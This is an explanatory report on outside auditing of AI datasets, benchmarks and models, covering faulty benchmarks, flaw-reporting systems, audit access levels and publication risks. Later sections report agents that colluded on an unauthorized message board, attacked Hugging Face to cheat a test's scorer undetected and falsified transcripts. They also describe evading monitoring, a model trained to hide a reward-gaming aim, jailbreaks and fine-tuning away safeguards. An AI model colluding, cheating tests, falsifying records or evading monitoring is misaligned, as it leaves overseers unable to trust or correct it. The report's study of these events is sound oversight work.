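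Releasing a cleaned dataset did not remove existing copies of the old one or the models trained on it. LAION urged people who had copies to delete or clean them, but could not force them to. Thiel praised the new version and asked developers to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old one, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An early version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images, stayed online until the company Runway removed it that same week.

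This case is good evidence for publishing training data. Thiel could not have searched a private dataset in this way, and the companies that keep theirs private also collect images from the web. But LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before a tip led him to search it.

### Wrong answers in public tests

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, get much more attention than datasets because companies compete on the scores. One of the best known is SWE-bench, published in 2023. Its tasks come from real bug reports in open-source programs. The model writes a fix, and the benchmark runs hidden tests to see whether the fix works.

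The first version of SWE-bench had so many faulty tasks that OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional checks and found that the original checks were still too weak in 26 of those 500 tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faults like these made 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard wrong.

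Other tasks had checks that were too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the checks looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in its own models and in Anthropic's and Google's, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

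OpenAI had a stake in the findings because it had helped make SWE-bench Verified and the strict checks made its models look worse than they were. But it published examples of the faulty tasks, which anyone can compare with the public benchmark.

University researchers had no such stake in most of the benchmarks they examined. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faults in how they judged success, seven had faults in the tasks themselves, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Some of the faults were large:

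| Benchmark | What it tests | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | An agent could score 100% without completing any job |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | An agent that gave only empty replies scored 38% |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Weak checks raised the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | Using websites | Faulty text matching overstated performance by 5.2% |

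The empty replies succeeded on τ-bench because some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow customers to change. An agent passes these by leaving the booking alone, so the agent that did nothing passed them too, and it beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*SABER* (2025) found different faults in the same benchmark. Some airline tasks had contradictory booking rules, and some shopping tasks told the agent to use "the credit card" of a customer who had several. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a site that compares agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to a version without them. Sierra, the software company that made the benchmark, later corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, many of the corrections came from outside audits, especially one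 by Amazon, and others from contributors including Anthropic. This is close to what Raymond predicted, since several groups found different faults and the maker adopted their repairs.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Outsiders sometimes agree that a test has errors but not on how many. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no pictures and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it.

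FutureHouse blamed the way the exam was made. Question writers had to produce questions that leading models got wrong, which rewarded trick questions, and reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if this would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, so the counting rule may explain part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's.

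In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Experts judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted the questions as a further check. Two teams then separately proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between or combined them. The researchers left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain.

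Some revisions corrected an explanation or the formatting, and a question counted as uncertain if the experts could not settle it, so this does not mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The effect on scores is a better guide to how many questions had serious errors. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the questions must have had serious errors, which is near the earlier estimates. Alibaba gains when models score higher, but it published the revised questions with the reasons for the changes, so its rivals can check them.

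### AI systems as reviewers

Heartbleed survived because few people had the time and skill to read the code. AI models could do much more of this reading, and OpenAI has tried using them to review a benchmark. After it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks. The best models' success rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its subsequent audit of that benchmark too.

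An automated filter read the instructions, the hidden checks and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the checks and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish truly incomplete instructions from ones a good programmer would understand. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

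The estimate casts doubt on high scores as well as low ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score about 70%, so one that scored 80% must have passed some broken ones. Some of its repairs may have been incomplete but passed because the checks were weak.

The AI reviewers were more cautious than the engineers and were especially likely to miss weak checks. The engineers chose weak checks as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the AI process. Still, the AI reviewers did most of what the paid engineers did, on a benchmark that OpenAI had recently recommended. An outside group with a modest budget could now run a similar audit if the developer has published the tasks and checks, though people would still have to decide which of the reported faults were real.

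### Errors in the code for Google's Gemma

Google released Gemma, a family of open-weight models, in February 2024. Unsloth, a small company that makes software for training such models further, noticed that Gemma's loss, or prediction error, differed from what it expected. Within about two weeks of the release, its founders listed eight problems in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael, 2024).

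One of the faults was probably a misprint in Google's paper. Most of the others were small differences between the calculations used to train Gemma and those that popular software performed when people ran or retrained it. For example, some software left out a marker that should open every text, and some rounded numbers too early. Another difference was in the activation function, a formula that the model applies to its internal values. Han (2024) explains in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that Gemma was trained with an approximate version, but some software used the exact one. The exact version is more accurate mathematically, but it gives worse results here because training fitted Gemma's weights to the approximation.

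By the time Unsloth published its list, Hugging Face's software already had a fix for one of the rounding errors, and a fix for the activation function was under discussion. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, a member of Google's Gemma team wrote that he had been in touch with Daniel for weeks. These repairs were quick because they changed a few lines of code and did not change the weights. They also required no training data, so an open-weight release was enough.

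Unsloth looked for faults because its customers needed Gemma to work, which also gave it a reason to keep looking. When Google released Gemma 4, Unsloth reported more errors that affected everyone's software, including one that raised the loss to between 300 and 400 when it should have been 10 to 15. It also announced that training the model now worked properly "only in Unsloth". A company that sells software can profit from finding a fault before its competitors do, so it may be slower than a university to share the fix.

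### Flaw reports against OLMo's model card

Faults are harder to define in a chatbot's answers. Every language model makes mistakes, and the same model can answer a question well one minute and badly the next. If a chatbot invents cases that a lawyer then cites in a court filing, this may be one of the model's ordinary errors or a sign of a deeper problem. Ai2 and its partners tried to settle such questions at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2024. They used OLMo's model card as the standard and counted it as a flaw if the model systematically did something the card ruled out.

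*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which participants tried to prove a model card wrong. The organisers wrote a new card for the exercise, with claims they knew were too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo could handle all common uses of a language model, and a separate program, WildGuard, would block harmful ones. A flaw report had to include the prompts, the model's answers and an argument that they contradicted the card. Judges then assessed whether the problem was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the occasions when the model had behaved properly.

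Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Most reports failed at the first stage of review. Many participants were used to software security, where one successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, and they submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. But if a model card says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, one request getting through is consistent with that claim. Disproving it would take evidence of a higher failure rate, such as 40 out of 100 requests getting through when written as poems.

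To keep people interested, the judges offered $50 for a striking single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants responded with many jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks, but the $50 prizes he won in between persuaded him to continue. He learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350 in all.

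Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card's claim to cover all common uses seemed to include legal advice. He showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The judges changed the card to exclude legal advice. While checking other reports, they also found they had connected WildGuard incorrectly. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo did not always refuse.

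McGregor and colleagues think the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistakes, though this depends on whether they read the card. OLMo itself could still give bad legal advice, and a developer that wanted to avoid flaw reports could promise almost nothing in its card. The researchers suggest that developers also list the uses for which they have evidence of safety, as in a safety case, so that all other uses are excluded from the start.

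### Faults that nobody has found

All these cases began with someone finding a fault, so they cannot show how many faults outsiders miss. They also involve famous material, while thousands of less popular datasets and model cards may have errors that nobody has looked for.

The search methods can also miss faults. Thiel's fingerprints could identify only images that someone had already catalogued. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that its model often failed. That helps find checks that are too strict, but it tends to miss checks that are too weak, because those let a model pass. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so any broken tasks among the other 445 went uncounted.

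Statisticians have a way to estimate what reviewers have missed, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search the same material without consulting each other. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then:

*estimated total = a × b ÷ c*

Suppose two teams find 40 and 30 faults in a benchmark, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60, and together they have found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered. If they had only 5 in common, the estimate would be 240, and most of the faults would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

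A developer could pay for two such searches, and publication would let outsiders do them without its help. Until more people do such searches, these cases suggest that outsiders find serious faults when they have a reason to look, such as prize money, a leaderboard or a product that depends on the model.

### From a report to a repair

Software companies and security researchers have a routine for dealing with faults. The finder reports the fault privately to the company, which triages the report by reproducing the fault, judging how serious it is and passing it to the right team. The company then repairs the fault, and both sides publish an account once users have had time to update.

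People who find faults in AI systems often improvise rather than follow the usual routine for reporting them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who has found many weaknesses in AI models, said his process amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. LAION complained that it heard about Stanford's findings from a Bloomberg journalist the day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. An earlier warning might have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. Stanford did send the links to child-protection organisations, which could get the images taken down.

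Reports of flaws are hard to triage because a chatbot's behaviour depends on many things. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version, its settings, whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product, and where the user was. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name and either nothing or a blank space for the rest.

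Repairs can also take longer than in ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, as happened with Gemma, but no single line causes a model to give bad legal advice. The developer has to retrain the model, add a filter or warn users. Publishing the flaw before the developer has acted helps users avoid it but may also help attackers, so the reviewer and the developer need to agree on when to publish.

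### When one flaw affects many companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot often works on its competitors' too, because developers train their models in similar ways on similar data. A researcher who finds one has to tell each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases, and found that they differed in almost every respect. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels at all.

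The researchers also found little evidence that AI companies publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could well have the same weakness. If someone reports a jailbreak only to OpenAI, Google may not learn about it until an attacker uses it on Google's model.

Several of the same researchers had called in 2025 for standard flaw reports and a shared system to distribute them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system might work. A central office would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels relevant to them. For instance, Meta could receive all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a security agency could receive all reports about cyberattacks.

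FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30. The program turns the answers into a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

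The designers tested early versions of the system with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had already found. The designers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system cannot make companies act on the reports they receive, and the Belfer Center found that they seldom gave an adequate public response even to significant risks.

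### Legal protection for researchers

Some researchers hesitate to look for flaws because the company could close their accounts or sue them. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime, for example, can break its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith and in line with established rules for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for such research.

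Much depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves at the time, so a researcher could not know in advance whether a promise covered her. The proposal's central condition was that the company should not make that decision alone.

Security researchers already have some legal protection, but it may not cover tests for discrimination or harmful advice. Harley Geiger, a lawyer who works on rules for hackers, argued at the Stanford workshop that lawmakers should extend the protection to these tests. He said that real examples of research abandoned out of fear would help persuade lawmakers. Such examples are hard to collect because a researcher who gives up usually has nothing to publish.

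People who study downloaded models and datasets need less protection from developers. Ai2 cannot close the account of someone who runs OLMo on her own computer. She can still break the law, as Thiel might have done if he had saved the images he was looking for. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems include a warning about this. FLARE-AI does not accept reports that involve child abuse material and directs the sender to the authorities.

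## How much access a reviewer needs

The reviewers who found faults in LAION-5B, SWE-bench and OLMo worked from material that anyone could download. They could not have investigated the break-ins of summer 2026 in the same way, because the models responsible were running in private tests and only the companies had the transcripts of what each model wrote and did.

Companies can overlook things in these records too. The search that uncovered the three break-ins by Anthropic's models covered about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR. METR's involvement therefore helped expose the mistake before METR had read any of the missing transcripts. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, from January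 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Outsiders who can use a model may still be unable to tell how capable it is. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the results fitted the existing trend, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. Without that evidence, METR would have needed to write harder tasks.

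### Trading access for data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor is allowed to see. They then varied three resources together:

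- **Access** began with the model's output alone. The next step added its raw score or word probabilities, and further steps added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries the auditor could make.
- **Computing power** was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

The researchers trained and tested probes 64 times for each combination of access and number of queries, varying the random choices each time. They drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If one curve includes both high access with few queries and low access with many queries, an auditor can make up for having less access by using more queries.

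| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to scores and hidden layers |
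| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

The classifiers in the first two tasks were simple programs that sorted cases into two categories. Each took five numbers as input and learned from invented data. For the fairness task, the researchers adjusted the training so that some classifiers treated the two groups almost equally and others very differently. The probe had to estimate:

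*fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|*

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

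For example, imagine a bank's model that approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If an auditor submits 50 applications from each group, the standard error of her estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true gap, is:

*√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.10*

The standard error is 10 percentage points, as large as the gap between the groups. With 5,000 applications from each group, it falls to 1 point. The reviewer needs more applications, and access to the model's hidden layers would add little.

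Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that the model classified the opposite way. A bank could do this to make its model appear to approve an applicant whom it actually rejects. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

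With outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it retains more information about the input the model actually received. More queries helped up to about 100, and a larger probe rarely helped.

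Even with every layer, the average score was only about 0.69. A real developer might also falsify the internal signals it gives the auditor. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than swapping one output, but an auditor would need many samples and a good probe to detect the falsification.

For the third task, the researchers used existing conversations with four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each one, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

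Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 conversations and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

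The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on but 0.67 on other types, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who seemed dangerous. For some types, more access or more data lowered the score. The probes may have learned to detect signs that someone had told the model to lie, which would not help with a model that lied for another reason.

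These experiments are good evidence that different audits need different resources, but weak evidence about how much access a reviewer of a frontier model needs. A classifier with five inputs is far simpler than a chatbot, and even the lie-detection task used models smaller than the leading ones. The probes also learned from examples the researchers had labelled as honest or dishonest, and someone looking for an unknown fault has no such labels. A better method might achieve more with the same access. The researchers also did not test what an auditor could learn by retraining a model or reading its developer's files.

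### Searching for a planted objective

Reviewers may need the training data when they don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about a list of invented quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model to exploit these quirks and not to admit that this was its aim.

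Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover it.

This experiment was more like a real investigation than the lie-detection task was, because the teams had to work out what was wrong as well as measure it. But only one team lacked the extra access, so its failure could partly reflect bad luck or a poor choice of method. The results also don't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because the successful teams had both. The training data included documents describing the quirks, an obvious clue that a real developer's data might not contain.

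### Three levels of access

The code of practice under the EU's AI law calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (ALs) to make it more precise. Access Levels describe what a reviewer receives, whereas the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

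| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk to society |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

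They suggest that AL3 could also suit cases where technical tools let a reviewer study a model's internal activity without obtaining the weights. For instance, a company could offer certain kinds of analysis through a controlled connection. Reviewers would have less freedom than with their own copy, but the company would be less likely to lose control of the model.

More access can help reviewers avoid both underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities. A reviewer might miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses to display it, or exaggerate one because she had no time to repeat a lucky result. Access to word probabilities can make estimates less variable, and details of the company's own tests can show what the company forgot to check. Time also matters. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days, far longer than the teams that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

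Real reviews don't always fit one level. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access. But Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a small number of tests itself. It therefore learned much more than its own tests could have revealed, but had to trust Anthropic for most of the evidence.

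### Six days at OpenAI

People who investigate a real incident may need records more than access to the model. During a six-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee visited OpenAI three times. The incident fell outside California's narrow reporting requirements, and the investigators agreed with OpenAI on the scope of their work. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

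The investigators asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together. At OpenAI's request, they also asked whether the test the agents were taking contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out several questions that matter for preventing another attack. These included how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI reported that its agents later compromised more of its systems.

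The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and a partial record of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board's messages, but the copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

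On the second visit, the reviewers measured how much was missing from the transcripts by picking messages at random and searching for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to an agent. They concluded they had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board during the main week of the incident.

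They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how an automated program would score their test, so that they could cheat undetected. Stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out others that the agents had hidden better. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have trusted the records too much.

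The return visits are strong evidence for letting reviewers request data and test whether it is complete. The investigators still had to ask OpenAI for everything, because they could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model, so its own researchers could not query it either.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents overlooked a large amount of data at one point and often accepted the attackers' view of events. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models identified in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

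OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says the published report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators admit that concern about future access affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

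### What Anthropic's private evidence changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give two examples of what confidential evidence can add. The first review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) argued that this risk was low, partly because Anthropic's models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.

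Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report and relied on no other evidence from the company. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

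The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes their agreement that the risk is low less reassuring. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's precautions stay the same.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it published the review without redactions.

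A reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can warn the public when the redactions hide something important. Anthropic gave METR both versions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In November, METR published a second review, covering the section on automating AI research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much greater access, sharing the private version and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered.

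The extra data did not settle every question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared alongside the review, explains that much of the evidence later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning that depends on the redacted evidence.

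Access to a company's systems can also lead to fixes. In October 2026, METR reported several ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. When the review began, that monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, but OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

### Reviewing the risk tests for gpt-oss

Reviewers can sometimes improve a test without access to the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what criminals could do with the weights. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. They received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training and tests, and could question the researchers for an hour.

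According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. OpenAI added training data about correcting faulty laboratory procedures and tested the model on new problems of this kind that had not leaked into its training. It also replaced an outdated virology test with the latest version, tried better tools to help the model complete tasks, and more clearly explained its assumptions about attackers' skills and budgets. METR published a summary of its own review that October.

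Half the recommendations had no such effect, and the card gives OpenAI's own account of what it changed. But the reviewers influenced the tests while OpenAI could still decide not to release the weights. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss afterwards could repeat some of the work or try a more effective way of making the model dangerous, but could no longer affect that decision.

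## What publication gives to attackers, rivals and the models being tested

Releasing weights is irreversible. Publishing documents and tests also has drawbacks, though usually smaller ones. A criminal can study a company's safeguards, a competitor can copy its methods, and test questions can enter the training data of the next model. The drawbacks vary with the material, so a good reason for withholding weights may not justify withholding a test report.

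### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Programmers have long disagreed about whether publishing code mainly helps people who repair faults or people who exploit them. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that under ideal conditions publication helps both equally. His argument starts from how testers find bugs.

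Suppose that each hour of random testing has a small chance *Eᵢ* of triggering bug *i*. The chance that the bug is still undetected after *t* hours is *e^(−Eᵢt)*. Testers find the common bugs early and leave mostly rare ones behind. In a large program with many more rare bugs than common ones, the remaining bugs together give an attacker this chance of success per hour:

*attack rate = sum of Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt) for all bugs ≈ K/t*

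*K* depends on the initial quality of the code. If *K* is 1 and testers have spent 1,000 hours on a published program, the attack rate is 1/1,000, so an attacker who reads the same code needs about 1,000 hours to find a flaw.

Now suppose the company keeps the code secret, which makes bugs ten times harder for everyone to find (*L* = 10). The testers' 1,000 hours achieve only as much as 100 hours with the code, so they leave more bugs behind:

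*attack rate for someone with the code = K ÷ (t/L) = LK/t = 10/1,000 = 1/100*

But the attacker doesn't have the code either, and works at a tenth of the speed:

*attack rate for someone without the code = (LK/t) ÷ L = K/t = 1/1,000*

The attacker again needs about 1,000 hours, because secrecy has left more flaws in the program but made them harder to find, and the two effects cancel out.

Secrecy helps if the testers can see the code and the attackers can't. If insiders with the code did all 1,000 hours of testing, an outside attacker would need about 10,000 hours. Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly in commercial software, where tens of thousands of outside testers soon take over from a few dozen insiders. It may last longer for an AI company that can run automated tests on its private model continuously.

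### Why released weights break the symmetry

In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson set out the assumptions behind his result: there are many bugs, they are independent of one another, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He did not claim that real systems meet these conditions. Unlike released weights, the code for a public test or for a filter on a company's own servers comes fairly close, since the owner can repair it when someone reports a fault.

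The main problem is that released models are hard to fix. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer cannot recall a released model or make people install a safer version. People usually want patches for ordinary software because its flaws endanger them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

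This changes the result of Anderson's calculation. Suppose a company releases weights after 100 hours of testing, and the public contributes another 900. The repaired version has an attack rate of 1/1,000, but a criminal's old copy stays at 1/100. The criminal may also have a published list of the old copy's flaws.

Attackers who have a model's weights may not need to search for flaws, because they can train the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. A criminal with no technical skill can download one of these models.

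Releasing one model can also make others easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The method also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open-weight Llama 2. But a company that hosts a model can inspect a customer's training examples and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

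### The marginal-risk test

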